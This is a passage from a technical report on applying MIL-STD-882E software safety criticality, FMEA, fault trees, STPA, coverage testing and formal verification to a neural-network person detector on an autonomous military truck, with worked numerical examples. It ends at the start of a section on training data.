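Nagy and Sivapragasam advise programs to aim for category 3 when a function could cause a Catastrophic mishap, because category 3 does not require full code-level analysis, which they think is probably impossible for a learned function. They suggest, among other things, putting a human operator in the loop.

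Nagy and Miller (2021) argue in *Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence System Safety* that if designers add human involvement, the function becomes less critical and no code check is required. The matrix supports this for a Critical function, whose SwCI changes from 1 to 2 when it moves from category 1 to category 2, but not for a Catastrophic one. An operator who can only step in and stop the truck puts a Catastrophic function in category 2 at best, where it remains at SwCI 1 and still requires code analysis.

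Even category 2 requires enough time to intervene. Suppose the truck's network should detect people at 30 meters and the brakes slow the truck by 4 meters per second every second. At 8 meters per second, the truck needs 8 meters to stop, which leaves 22 meters, or 2.75 seconds. If video and radio delays take one second, a remote operator has 1.75 seconds to notice that the truck is not braking, decide that the network has missed someone, and press the stop button. At a walking pace of 1.5 meters per second, the operator would have almost 19 seconds. The control category can therefore depend on a speed limit, and the program should record that limit with the rating.

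A person can have the authority to intervene without having enough time to do so. The Army scale that Mutuel describes separates AI decisions that a person can override from those that nobody can, so the truck with a stop button would count as overridable at either speed. Under MIL-STD-882, it could be in category 2 at walking pace and category 1 at full speed.

Nagy and Miller offer a method for planning the human's role in detail. Analysts list every task, judge how well the machine and the person can each perform it, and color-code the answers. They then check whether the person can observe the machine, predict what it will do and direct it. Nagy and Miller applied the method to the delivery robots, whose control screen lets a user take over, cancel a delivery, check the recipient visually, or switch from the learned recognition method to a conventional one.

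The method is most convincing for mission planning, since a user can study a proposed route before the robots leave. It is weaker for recognizing the recipient, because the user checks the identity "as seen by the robot", and a poor camera image could cause both the robot and the user to misidentify the recipient. Nagy and Miller concede that this check may not be feasible in other systems, where the risk might have to be accepted. They also call final approval "meaningless" if users lack confidence in how well the algorithm is handling real conditions.

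### Decision aids that only inform an operator

A contractor may seek a still lower rating by removing the network's control of the brakes. For example, a remote driver could steer the truck while the network only draws boxes around people on the driver's screen. The contractor could call this category 4, because the software provides information and the driver makes the decisions. For a Catastrophic mishap, category 4 gives SwCI 3, which requires neither design nor code analysis, even though the network's parameters and miss rate would be unchanged.

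The definition of category 4 makes this hard to justify. It covers "safety-related" information, a term the standard reserves for Marginal and Negligible consequences. Information that could lead to a death is safety-critical by definition, even though the matrix contains a cell for category 4 with Catastrophic severity. Category 4 also applies only if the operator need not act to avoid a mishap, but here the driver must brake.

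The rating should depend on how the driver uses the display. If the video is so dim or compressed that the driver relies on the boxes, a missing box could lead directly to a death, which fits the description of a category 2 display and gives an index of SwCI 1. If the driver has a clear view, and several independent mechanisms such as the scanner also guard against a missed person, category 3 and SwCI 2 are plausible. A reviewer can test the rating by asking how the driver would avoid a person if the box were missing.

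A learned function can become more critical without any change to the software. If a display draws boxes around detected objects, drivers who have seen it work for months may stop searching the picture for themselves, making the aid their main means of detection. Task 208 requires the contractor to update the analysis after operational changes as well as design changes, so the program should keep checking how drivers use the display.

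### Whether operators catch the errors

All of these lower ratings depend on the assumption that a person will notice when the network is wrong. Nagy and Miller's own failure modes give reasons to doubt this, since operators may trust a system too much, misunderstand it, or be overwhelmed by the pace of events. They expect training to deal with errors that users introduce, but they report no trial of how many machine errors users catch. They also acknowledge that the color ratings in their method are subjective.

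An operator's overall miss rate can understate how many people the operator and the network will both miss. Suppose the truck meets 10,000 people and the network misses 100 of them. Those 100 will tend to be the hard cases, such as someone crouching at dusk, so an operator who overlooks 5 percent of people overall may overlook 40 percent of these. Then both would miss 40 people, eight times the 5 expected from the operator's overall rate.

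A program that wants credit for human review therefore needs to measure how often operators catch the network's own misses. Testers could mix recordings in which the network failed to detect someone into long stretches of normal driving, and count how often operators press the stop button in time. The misses should be about as rare as in service, because operators who expect one every few minutes will watch more closely than on an ordinary shift. Even if operators did well, they would not be a sufficient safeguard, because their vigilance depends largely on procedures and training, which the standard warns against using alone for a Catastrophic hazard.

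## Identifying hazards: failure modes, fault trees and control analysis

The software criticality index determines how much analysis the truck's person detector needs, but the program still has to find the ways the detector could contribute to a collision. MIL-STD-882 requires a systematic search for hazards but doesn't prescribe a method. Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) traces how the failure of a part could lead to harm. Fault tree analysis starts with the harm and works back to the combinations of causes that could produce it. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) identifies commands that would be dangerous in some situation, even if nothing has failed.

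### Failure modes of the person detector

*RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (2020) divides an FMEA into four stages. Analysts list the ways each part could fail, identify the causes and effects, rank the failures by risk, and act on the worst. For a valve, the failures might be "stuck open", "stuck closed" and "leaking", each with its own effect.

Listing a neural network's neurons or layers, as an analyst would list valves, yields little. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017), a study of the car industry's functional safety standard, points out that a random change to a neuron's connection in service is an ordinary fault in the software that runs the network. Other faults, such as a poor training set or a poor choice of layers, are specific to machine learning. Whatever the fault, the component fails by giving a wrong output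 for some input, so a worksheet with a row for each of a million parameters would have much the same entry in every effects cell. The rows would also go out of date, because retraining on slightly different data can rearrange the network's internal structure.

*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) is an attempt to look inside a network anyway. It adapts HAZOP, a method in which analysts apply prompts such as "more", "less" and "late" to each part of a design, to a system that uses the object detector YOLO. The adapted method examines layers individually in models with up to five layers and groups them into blocks in larger models. The failures it lists at this level include convolutional layers not extracting features accurately. Such entries may help a developer debug the detector, but a safety engineer can't tell from them whether the truck will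 keep driving when it should stop or brake when nothing is there.

Salay and colleagues conclude that failure analysis is no different for a learned component than for other software. This is right about the procedure, but "wrong output" is too coarse for a hazard log because different wrong outputs have different consequences. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022) separates a missed object, a misclassified object and an input unlike the training data. For the truck, a list by function could start with five rows:

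| Failure mode | Possible causes | Effect on the truck |
|---|---|---|
| Missed person | Small or partly hidden body; fog; few similar training images | No braking command, and a collision if nothing else stops the truck |
| False alarm | Shadow or object shaped like a person | Sudden braking; the vehicle behind may hit the truck |
| Late output | Overloaded processor; slow image transfer | Braking starts too late |
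| Wrong position | Misaligned camera; sloping ground | The software places the person outside the truck's path and does not brake |
| Confident output on unfamiliar input | Clothing, weather or terrain absent from the training images | A clear-road score that gives a monitor no sign of doubt |

The last row reflects how developers build most classifiers. *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* (Doran and Reif, 2020) notes that most neural networks have no default "don't know" output. Nothing in the design ensures that an unfamiliar image will produce a middling score, though an analyst might expect one.

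Analysts need evidence for the causes column, since their intuitions about what makes a person hard to see may not apply to a network. In simulated driving tests in *From Failure to Alignment* (2026), a pedestrian detector failed systematically on children and also failed at short distances. The vehicle braked late for at least one adult in bright clothing, although most analysts would have listed dark clothing as a cause. Fog lowered the detector's confidence and slowed its output. The fog test had only five runs for each type of pedestrian, and the detector was unreliable even in the baseline, so these results suggest causes to investigate but do not give failure rates.

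The effects column should state how long a failure must last before it matters. In an example in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the tracking software loses a stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. The truck has 22 meters in which to detect a person before it is too late to stop. At ten images per second, that gives the network about 27 images. Misses are unlikely to be independent, because the images show the same person in the same light. If they were independent, a network that missed 1 percent of images would practically never miss 27 in a row. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) assumes that images taken within a meter of travel are probably highly correlated, and that little correlation remains after 10 meters. On that assumption, the truck gets only two or three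 roughly independent chances to detect the person.

### What published analyses found

Several researchers have used FMEA on networks by examining their outputs. *Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) describes a version for classifiers, by Salay and others, that identifies failure modes and risk levels in perception models. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) ranks confusions between traffic signs by driving scenario. Reading a 60 km/h limit as 120, for example, could cause dangerous speeding. The truck's analysts could similarly rank mistaking a person for tall grass, which could be fatal, above mistaking a person for a cyclist, which is harmless if the truck brakes for both.

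In *Evaluation of the Safety Risks*, Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues (2021) at the Naval Postgraduate School studied proposed military AI aids that would recommend how to respond to incoming missiles and drones. They divided an engagement into sensing, communicating, engaging and assessing the result, and traced how failures led to mishaps in three invented scenarios.

In a ship-defense scenario, eight of the nine failure modes involved what the team labeled AI programming, such as outdated data on enemy tactics. In an area-defense scenario, a strategic aid and a tactical aid disagreed about which threat to engage. Only one of the seven failure modes in that scenario involved AI programming, and the other six concerned delays, mistrust, and how the disagreement was handled. These counts are based on the team's judgment and don't measure how often each failure would occur.

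The label "AI programming" is also a poor one to copy. *Safety in AI-Enabled Warfare Decision Aids* (Johnson, 2022) gives the example of identifying a hostile threat as non-hostile, which a network can do even if no programmer made a mistake. An engineer who recorded "programming error" as the cause of the truck's failure to detect the child might send reviewers to the code when the problem was a lack of children in the training images. Devoid and Middendorf search for causes with four separate analyses, covering the data, the model, the operating conditions and how the component fits into the system. These make better headings for the causes column.

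### The replacement for MIL-STD-1629A

The traditional US military procedure for FMEA is MIL-STD-1629A, *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980). The Department of Defense cancelled it in 1998, but aerospace and defense engineers still use it. SAE (2026) issued a successor, SAE 1025, on January 1. The new standard includes a software FMEA, which teams update when the software changes, and a quantitative criticality analysis based on calculated or estimated failure rates. Its scope statement doesn't mention machine learning.

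The department planned to adopt SAE 1025 in July 2026. SAE's page lists the standard as issued but does not record an adoption, so a program office should confirm its status before citing it as adopted. Gaens (2026), in a July notice for an *ASQ RRD series webinar*, states that SAE 1025 inherited some of MIL-STD-1629A's flaws and introduced others. The truck contract should specify the five functional rows whichever procedure it cites, because citing either one does not guarantee a useful list of failure modes for a network.

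An FMEA "risk priority number" cannot replace the standard's risk level, because it can rank a frequent false alarm above a rare, fatal miss. *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) describes the common practice of combining scores for severity, occurrence and chance of detection into this number. If a team multiplies scores from 1 to 10, the fatal miss might get 10 × 2 × 4 = 80 and the false alarm 4 × 8 × 4 = 128.

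FMEA also tends to treat failures one at a time. Suppose the truck needs 8 meters to stop and normally detects a person at 30 meters. If fog cuts the detection distance to 12 meters, the truck still stops in time. If fog instead delays the output by 0.6 seconds, the truck travels another 4.8 meters before braking, but it still stops in time with detection at 30 meters. If both happen at once, the truck needs 12.8 meters but detects the person at only 12, so it can't stop in time.

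### Fault trees

Fault trees are designed for such combinations. Analysts put one unwanted event at the top, such as "truck strikes a person in its path", and connect it to its causes through gates. The event above an AND gate occurs only if every event below it occurs. The event above an OR gate occurs if any of them does. For two independent causes with probabilities p₁ and p₂:

AND: p₁ × p₂

OR: 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), or roughly p₁ + p₂ when both are small

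The truck strikes someone if a person is in its path AND it does not brake in time. It does not brake in time if the brakes fail OR the command to brake never reaches them OR the person goes undetected. With the laser scanner installed, the person goes undetected only if the network misses them AND the scanner misses them.

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) contains a worked fault tree for an emergency braking system with a learned sign detector. One basic event covers random hardware failures, and another covers insufficient performance by the learned component, either a false alarm or a miss. The probabilities are budgets from earlier work rather than measurements. This is a legitimate way to use a fault tree, because engineers can start from a tolerable collision probability and work down to the miss rate that the network must achieve. They then have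 to test whether the network achieves that rate.

Engineers can't simply add a network's miss rate to its false alarm rate, because the miss rate is a share of the images with people and the false alarm rate is a share of the images without people. Suppose 1 image in 100 contains a person, and the network misses 1 percent of those and raises a false alarm on 0.1 percent of the rest. Its total error rate is then 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001, or about 1.1 per 1,000 images, and about nine-tenths of the errors are false alarms. A developer could therefore halve the total error rate by reducing false alarms alone, without reducing the number of missed people.

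### When two detectors miss the same person

The multiplication at an AND gate is valid only if the causes are independent. Suppose the truck has two detectors, each of which misses 1 person in 100. If their misses are independent, both miss the same person once in 10,000 encounters:

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

Now suppose a tenth of each detector's misses come from a cause that affects both, such as fog. This is a common-cause failure. The shared cause defeats both detectors in 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 of encounters. The remaining misses, 0.009 for each detector, are still independent:

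0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009 ≈ 0.00108

That is about 1.08 in 1,000, nearly 11 times the first figure. If every double miss killed someone and the program measured risk per encounter, the hazard would move from probability level D (Serious risk) to level C (High risk). A third detector with the same weakness would barely lower the figure, because the shared cause alone accounts for 1 in 1,000.

Gottschalk and colleagues measured how strongly networks err on the same inputs. They trained image classifiers on small academic datasets, including handwritten characters and small photographs, and varied the training data, the architecture and the starting parameters. Even for the most diverse networks, the correlation between errors was close to 0.60, where 0 would mean no correlation and 1 would mean that they always fail together. If two detectors have the same miss rate p and a correlation ρ, the chance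 that both miss is:

p² + ρp(1 − p)

In the example where the detectors share a tenth of their misses, the correlation is about 0.1. At a correlation of 0.60, two detectors that each miss 1 person in 100 would both miss about 6 in 1,000, which is 60 times the rate if their misses were independent. The experiments make independence a poor default assumption, but they did not involve pedestrian detectors, so the truck's program should not adopt 0.60 as its own value.

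Training the networks to make different mistakes reduced the average correlation to zero but made the individual networks less accurate. Simulating different sensors, by giving the networks different views of three-dimensional digits, worked better but still fell short of the predictions for independent systems.

Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, found more mixed results. On small photographs, the errors of two convolutional networks, a type common in computer vision, were strongly correlated with each other but only weakly correlated with those of other kinds of model. Among language models fine-tuned on the same financial text, error correlations were more widespread. The researchers used small training samples and did not try to maximize accuracy. The errors of better-trained detectors might be more strongly correlated, since the images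 they still got wrong would tend to be the hard ones.

Engineers met the same problem in ordinary software when they had separate teams write versions of a program and let the versions vote. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts an experiment in which such versions failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A follow-up found that a few kinds of fault accounted for most of the shared failures. The paper also cites later work by Hatton showing that several versions can improve reliability without being independent. In the truck example, too, 1.08 in 1,000 is still about nine times better than one detector alone.

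Comparing two identical copies of a network can reveal a calculation error in one computer, but both copies will normally misjudge the same image in the same way. The laser scanner is a better check on the truck's network because it measures distance and does not rely on learning what a person looks like. The fault tree still needs a separate basic event for each cause that could disable both sensors, including fog, mud, a shared power supply and a knock that misaligns their common mount. Testers should also count the people whom both sensors miss.

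### STPA and accidents without failures

FMEA and fault trees both treat an accident as a chain of events, usually beginning with a failure. Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who developed STPA, argues that this approach leaves out accidents in which every component works as specified. Leveson treats safety as a property of the whole system, and reliability as how consistently a part meets its specification. Reliable parts can therefore interact dangerously, while a part that often fails can be harmless if the system fails safely.

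Suppose the truck stops for a soldier, who then bends down in front of the bumper, below the camera's field of view, to pick something up. The network correctly reports that the image contains no person, the software releases the brakes as specified, and the truck drives over the soldier. None of the five failure modes in the FMEA table has occurred, and a perfect score on the image test set would not have prevented the death.

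Mutuel presents STPA in four steps, which apply to the truck as follows.

1. Analysts define the purpose of the analysis. They ask the people with a stake in the system what they could lose, and identify the hazards that could lead to those losses. For the truck, a bystander could lose a life, and soldiers at the next depot could lose supplies if false alarms keep stopping the truck.
2. They model the control structure, a diagram of who or what commands each part and what feedback returns. The remote operator commands the driving software, which commands the brakes. The network issues no commands. It provides feedback, so its mistakes give the driving software a false picture of the road.
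3. They identify unsafe control actions, which are commands that lead to a hazard in a particular context. Each one gives the designers a constraint.
4. They identify loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe command might occur or why a safe command might not take effect. These yield requirements and test cases.

A control action can be unsafe in four ways. For the truck's brake command, they might be:

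| How the action is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not provide it | The software doesn't brake with a person in the truck's path |
| The controller provides it | The software brakes hard on an icy bend, and the truck slides into people at the roadside |
| It comes too early, too late or out of sequence | The software brakes when the person is only 5 meters away |
| It lasts too long or stops too soon | The software releases the brakes while a soldier is bending down in front |

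Task 208's functional hazard analysis would also have listed the early release of the brakes. With STPA, analysts also look for why a working controller would release them. Here, the software treats "no person in view" as "no person present". The truck therefore must not move until a sensor covering the ground in front of the bumper shows that the ground is clear. Testers can check this constraint with a dummy that drops out of the camera's view.

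### The Army's use of STPA on air-launched drones

The Army aviation safety office applied STPA to drones that an aircraft launches in flight. Its list of stakeholders included commanders, aircrews, remote operators, maintainers, troops on the ground and noncombatants. The analysis covered all of them and their equipment, because a hazard might arise between the aircraft and a command post even if the drone worked perfectly.

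Mutuel reports that the work identified missing interfaces and generated test cases that covered several disciplines. STPA could plausibly find interfaces that an FMEA would miss, because an FMEA has no row for a connection that nobody designed. But Mutuel gives no count or examples of the missing interfaces, and doesn't compare the results with an FMEA or fault tree of the same drones. The case shows that an Army office found STPA useful, but not that STPA finds more hazards than those methods.

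The office's lessons also suggest that results depend heavily on the analysts. The team needs a facilitator, trained key members, and representatives of operations, maintenance, engineering and training. For systems with AI, Mutuel concludes that such methods offer a way to make progress but are "not a complete solution".

### Getting from STPA to a risk level

STPA doesn't produce a probability, which the standard's risk matrix requires. The losses in step 1 indicate a severity category, but the risk acceptance authority can't use the four steps to determine whether the probability of hitting the soldier in front of the bumper is level C or level E. There is still good reason to do STPA first, because a fault tree without this scenario would give a precise probability for the wrong set of accidents.

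Engineers can often estimate the probability of a dangerous scenario by splitting it into parts they can count. Suppose field trials show that someone bends down out of view in front of a stopped truck once in 2,000 stops, and that the software releases the brakes in half of those cases. The dangerous release then occurs once in 4,000 stops. Engineers can include this event in a fault tree beside the failures, and the program can convert the rate to its chosen measure of exposure. Where trials can't provide such counts, assessors have to use the standard's verbal descriptions of probability and explain their choice.

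### Matching the method to the hazard

The methods differ in what they are likely to find, as some other hazards of the truck illustrate.

| Hazardous situation | Method most likely to find it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The network places a person a meter to the left of the true position | FMEA by function | A single wrong output with a direct effect |
| A power dip resets the camera and the scanner together | Fault tree | The analysts must ask whether the two inputs to the AND gate share a cause |
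| The operator and the software each assume that the other will check behind the truck before it reverses | STPA | No part has failed, and the gap is in the division of control |
| The network misses people who carry a new type of stretcher | Simulation or field trials | Analysts can't list an input that nobody has thought of |

For a learned component, the last row may matter most. The analysts in *From Failure to Alignment* found the late braking for bright clothing by running the simulation. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) suggests working backward from the failures testers find to their causes. This would give the truck's team new rows for its FMEA table and new events for its fault tree. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* notes that analysts can always add an "unknown failure mode" to the list. That makes the list formally complete but gives testers nothing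 specific to test.

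## Doing the required software analysis when the behavior is not in the code

Engineers can do some of the SwCI 1 tasks in MIL-STD-882E on the truck's person detector in the usual way. Other tasks are easy to finish but show little about whether the truck will stop for a person, and at least one can't be finished as written.

### What each index requires

| Task | Required at | What the person detector leaves to analyze |
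|---|---|---|
| Requirements analysis | SwCI 1 to 3 | Detection range, response time, operating conditions, and limits on misses and false alarms, but no full description of what a person looks like |
| Architecture analysis | SwCI 1 to 3 | Connections between the camera, network, scanner and brakes, and whether a fault in one can spread to another |
| Design analysis | SwCI 1 and 2 | The layers, loss function and training method, but no rule for recognizing people |
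| Code analysis | SwCI 1 | The ordinary code that prepares images, runs the network and acts on its score |
| Safety-specific testing | SwCI 1 to 4, in depth at 1 to 3 | Most of the direct evidence of how the network behaves |

The Joint Services Software Safety Authorities break these tasks into dozens of activities, five of which apply only at SwCI 1. For those five, engineers trace each safety function through the software from start to finish, walk through the code, inspect it for faults, run the most demanding kind of coverage test, and verify that every variable and functional statement in a safety-critical module has a "predefined behavior".

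The network fails that last check because each of its million parameters is a variable, and nobody decided in advance what any of them should do.

Other questions that the guide requires reviewers to ask still work well, such as whether corrupted data could lead to a wrong decision. If a memory fault altered the parameter file, the network might keep running but stop recognizing people. Ordinary code can guard against this by comparing the file's checksum with the approved version's each time the truck starts.

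Lowering the function to SwCI 2, as Nagy and Sivapragasam advise, would remove the five activities, but the guide would still require engineers to trace safety requirements to code. They can trace "detect any person within 30 meters" to the parameter file as a whole, but not to particular parameters within it.

Retraining adds to the work. At SwCI 1 to 3, the guide requires complete regression testing (repeating all the tests) for any safety-significant function that has changed. Retraining on 200 additional photographs of people in ponchos can change every parameter, so the team can't limit retesting to such images. The Department of Defense (2025) warns in its guidebook on testing AI-enabled systems that rapid configuration changes make it harder to generalize from particular tests.

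### Why full code coverage shows little

Coverage measures how much of the software's structure the tests exercise. The guide requires testers to run every statement at SwCI 1 to 3. At SwCI 1 and 2, they must also make every condition and decision evaluate to both true and false. SwCI 1 adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), in which testers show that each condition can change the decision's outcome by itself.

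Suppose the truck's ordinary code commands the brakes if the network or the scanner reports an obstacle and the truck is moving. This decision has three conditions and eight possible combinations, but four tests are enough for MC/DC:

| Test | Network reports a person | Scanner reports an obstacle | Truck is moving | Brake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | No | No | Yes | No |
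| 3 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | No | No | No |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the network's report, so they show that the report affects the decision. Tests 2 and 3 do the same for the scanner, and tests 1 and 4 for motion. If a programmer had typed "and" instead of "or" between the first two conditions, tests 1 and 3 would have exposed the mistake.

The code that runs the network has almost no decisions of this kind. It repeats the same arithmetic for each layer, and its only decision is whether to replace a negative sum with zero. That decision may be a single line of code that runs for every unit in the network, and one photograph will normally produce both positive and negative sums. Apart from error handling, that photograph may therefore be enough for full MC/DC. The same photograph would give the same coverage on an untrained network with random parameters.

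In *DeepXplore* (2017), Pei, Cao and colleagues compared code coverage with the share of a network's units that the tests activated. Ten randomly chosen inputs ran all of the code in every network they examined, but activated fewer than 34 percent of the units. Testers could aim to activate every unit, which would at least encourage more varied test images. But a unit can be active both when the network finds a person and when it misses one, so activating every unit would not show that the network's answers were right.

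Testers can complete MC/DC for a learned function in minutes, and a contractor could truthfully report 100 percent coverage for a detector that had never been trained. MC/DC is therefore a poor example of the code-level work that makes SwCI 1 so hard for a learned function, although Nagy and Sivapragasam use it as one. Coverage is still valuable for the code around the network, so a report should give the results for that code and for the network separately.

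Testing every possible input is not an alternative, because there are about 10^362,500 possible color images of 224 by 224 pixels with 256 levels per color channel.

### Four meanings of "nondeterministic"

Safety engineers often object that learned components are nondeterministic. The word can mean four different problems, and a control that works for one may not work for another.

*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) calls learning algorithms "fundamentally stochastic". Because training is random, two runs on the same photographs can produce networks that have the same miss rate but miss different people. This breaks the assumption that rebuilding software from the same design gives the same product. The program should therefore put the finished parameter file under configuration control, along with the training data, software versions and random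 starting values. Training several networks from different starting values would also show how much the result depends on chance.

A network can compute slightly different results from the same input, so testers can't assume that a test is repeatable. Computers round their results, so the order of additions matters. If a computer kept only three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 and then adding 0.4 again would give 100, but adding the two small numbers first would give 101. Chips that split a sum among many processors may add in a different order from one run to the next. The effect is usually tiny, but it could move a score from 0.5001 to 0.4999 and cancel a braking command that requires a score of at least 0.5.

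Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, measured this effect in September 2025. It gave a language model with 235 billion parameters the same prompt 1,000 times, with random word choice switched off, and got 80 different answers. The main cause was that the server processed requests in groups, and the group's size changed the order of the additions. When the lab rewrote the key calculations to keep the order fixed, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the software ran more slowly. The truck's computer can avoid most of this by always processing the same number of images at once. The program should also fix the chip and software versions, test on the truck's own hardware, and count how many test images score close to the threshold.

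The truck's parameters are frozen because a component that keeps learning after deployment is no longer the one the program tested. Delseny and colleagues, whose group included aircraft, rail and car companies, studied only components that finish learning before they enter service, and considered this restriction a reasonable first step toward certification.

The last problem, often called opacity, is that a frozen network can give the same answer every time for the same input and still be hard to predict. This violates the assumption behind design and code analysis, and fixing random seeds or the order of additions doesn't help. For the truck, opacity is the most serious of the four problems, although strictly speaking it isn't nondeterminism. Engineers can reduce it by restricting where the truck operates, testing more widely, and proving limited properties of the network.

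### The Navy's fourteen tasks

Nagy (2022), in *Tips for CDRLs/requirements when acquiring/developing AI-enabled systems*, assigns the Navy's fourteen level-of-rigor tasks for AI to five stages of development:

| Task | What the team does | Stages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Decides whether the function counts as AI | Requirements |
| 2 | Justifies using AI over ordinary code | Requirements |
| 3 | Justifies the function's autonomy | Requirements |
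| 4 | Reviews best practice for development | Requirements, architecture, testing |
| 5 | Compares the training set with a ranking of important attributes | Requirements, architecture, code |
| 6 | Sets the mix of primary and backup attributes | Requirements, architecture, code |
| 7 | Reviews how it generates or collects data | Requirements, architecture, code |
| 8 | Sets aside random test data before developers use the rest | Requirements, testing |
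| 9 | Tabulates expected and actual results when data are missing or sparse | Requirements, design, testing |
| 10 | Counts each type of right and wrong answer | Design, testing |
| 11 | Measures performance across score thresholds | Design, code, testing |
| 12 | Balances fit to the training data against performance on new data | Design |
| 13 | Analyzes subsystem hazards | Design, code, testing |
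| 14 | Reviews best practice for the algorithm | Design, code, testing |

The number of stages depends on how much confidence the program needs. Of the five confidence levels, the highest uses every stage. The next level omits the code stage, much as SwCI 2 omits code analysis, but still includes every task at some other stage. The lowest level recommends only tasks 1 to 4, at the requirements stage.

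None of the fourteen tasks involves working out what the parameters do. Even the code-stage tasks mostly concern data, hazards and measured performance. These are sensible sources of evidence, but a program can't present the tasks as the code analysis that SwCI 1 requires.

For Task 13, Nagy and Sivapragasam suggest improving the analysis by asking whether a corrupted interface would change the data that reaches the algorithm and, if so, whether the training set should include such data. For the truck, the interface might be the camera cable, and the corrupted data might be an image with its lower half missing. The team would have to decide whether to train the network on such images or have ordinary code reject them and stop the truck.

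In the paper that accompanies the slides, Nagy proposes an AI development plan that a program office can add to the contract's list of required deliverables. It consists of five documents:

- a justification report, covering tasks 1 to 3
- a best practices report on the type and structure of the training data
- a measurement report on the quality and quantity of the data
- a report on readiness for test and evaluation
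- tables of expected results when data are missing or sparse

The plan distinguishes missing data, which result from a fault, from sparse data, which occur when a working sensor has nothing to report. A blank image from a broken camera and an image of an empty road might both produce a low score for "person present", but only the image of the empty road is a reason to keep driving.

Nagy developed the plan over two years using the invented delivery robots and simulated training data with 17 attributes and five classes. Attributes are easier to rank in a table of sensor readings than in a photograph, because the truck's team would first have to choose the photograph's attributes, such as posture, clothing and distance. Nagy also accepts that no amount of preparation justifies confidence in how the model will respond to inputs nobody anticipated.

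In their presentation *Assurance in Context and Rigor for Employment of Autonomous Systems*, Lange, Coronado and colleagues (2024) combine the tasks with AMLAS, a method for building a safety argument about a learned component. They ask whether weak rigor in development would undermine that argument, which is a useful question for a reviewer. Like Nagy, they report no trial on an actual acquisition program, so a program office that adopts the tasks will probably have to work out some of the details itself.

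### What formal verification can prove

Formal verification uses mathematics to show that a property holds for every input in a defined set. The Department of Defense guidebook includes formal methods as a way to supplement testing.

A single unit with weights 0.25 and −0.375 and an offset of 0.05 shows how this works. For the inputs 1 and 0.5, the weighted sum is 0.1125. Any positive sum gives a score above 0.5, which here means "person". If each input can change by up to 0.1, the lowest possible sum is:

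0.25 × 0.9 − 0.375 × 0.6 + 0.05 = 0.05

The sum is still positive, so one calculation proves that none of the infinitely many changes within that range can alter the answer. If the inputs can change by 0.2, the lowest sum is −0.0125, and the inputs that produce it, 0.8 and 0.7, are a counterexample.

A full network is much harder to verify, because each unit that replaces negative values with zero may be on for some inputs in the range and off for others. With 300 such units, there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off, so verification tools use bounds and search to rule out most of them.

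In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues verified neural networks for an experimental system that helps uncrewed aircraft avoid collisions. Each network had about 13,000 parameters and five inputs, such as the distance and direction of another aircraft. The researchers proved that, within set input ranges, 42 of the networks would never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching.

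Tools have since handled much larger networks. In the 2022 edition of an annual verification competition, tools settled some of the problems involving VGG16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. But they checked a narrower property, whether small changes to the pixels of a particular image could change its label.

For the truck, specifying the property to prove is a bigger obstacle than the size of the network. The collision-avoidance inputs are physical quantities, so engineers could write down what "straight ahead and approaching" means, but nobody can write a formula that defines which images contain a person. The team could prove that the network would still detect the people in its 10,000 test photographs after slight changes in brightness. That would cover far more images than testing could, but not a person in a poncho who was in none of the photographs. The proof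 should also account for rounding on the truck's computer, since a result for exact arithmetic may not hold there.

### What interpretability can add

Interpretability researchers try to explain why a network gives a particular answer. One common technique produces a map of the pixels that most affected the score. If the map highlights reflective vests instead of bodies, the team has a possible failure mode to add to its FMEA table. The team can test this by editing the vests out of the photographs and checking whether the scores fall.

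The test is necessary because a convincing map can be wrong. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced networks' trained parameters with random ones. Some methods still produced much the same maps, so those maps could not have explained what the networks had learned. Interpretability is therefore most useful for deciding what to test next. Explaining one answer doesn't give every parameter a predefined behavior, so it can't complete the SwCI 1 task.

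### When tasks remain incomplete

If a program does not complete the SwCI 1 tasks, it records a High risk. The program manager must then document a decision either to commit the resources to complete the tasks or to prepare a formal assessment for acceptance of a High risk. The same rule applies to unspecified tasks, so a plan that never defines "code analysis" for the parameter file has the same result as one that skips it. The risk level is Serious for SwCI 2, Medium for SwCI 3 and Low for SwCI 4.

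More money may not help with the person detector, because spending cannot give a million trained parameters predefined behaviors. The program could redesign the truck to lower the index, or define substitute tasks. The Joint Services Software Safety Authorities allow a program to tailor their task table if the acquirer and the developer both approve. The substitutes might combine a checksum on the parameter file, proofs about the detector's behavior under brightness changes, and the Navy's tasks. The program should get approval before development starts, because a substitute proposed after the contractor fails a task will look like an excuse.

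Risk can remain after engineers finish the checklist. Appendix B of MIL-STD-882E advises them to assess their confidence in each safety-significant requirement and to treat insufficient evidence as risk. If a detector had full code coverage but few tests in snow, they would still have a gap in the evidence to record.

Good test results don't remove the High entry. Suppose the program estimates from trials that the probability of a fatal collision is 1 in 100,000 for its chosen exposure. That is level D, which makes a Catastrophic hazard Serious on the risk matrix. If the SwCI 1 tasks are incomplete, the software's contribution to risk is still High. The program manager needs to see both ratings and the reason they differ.

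## Checking the training data

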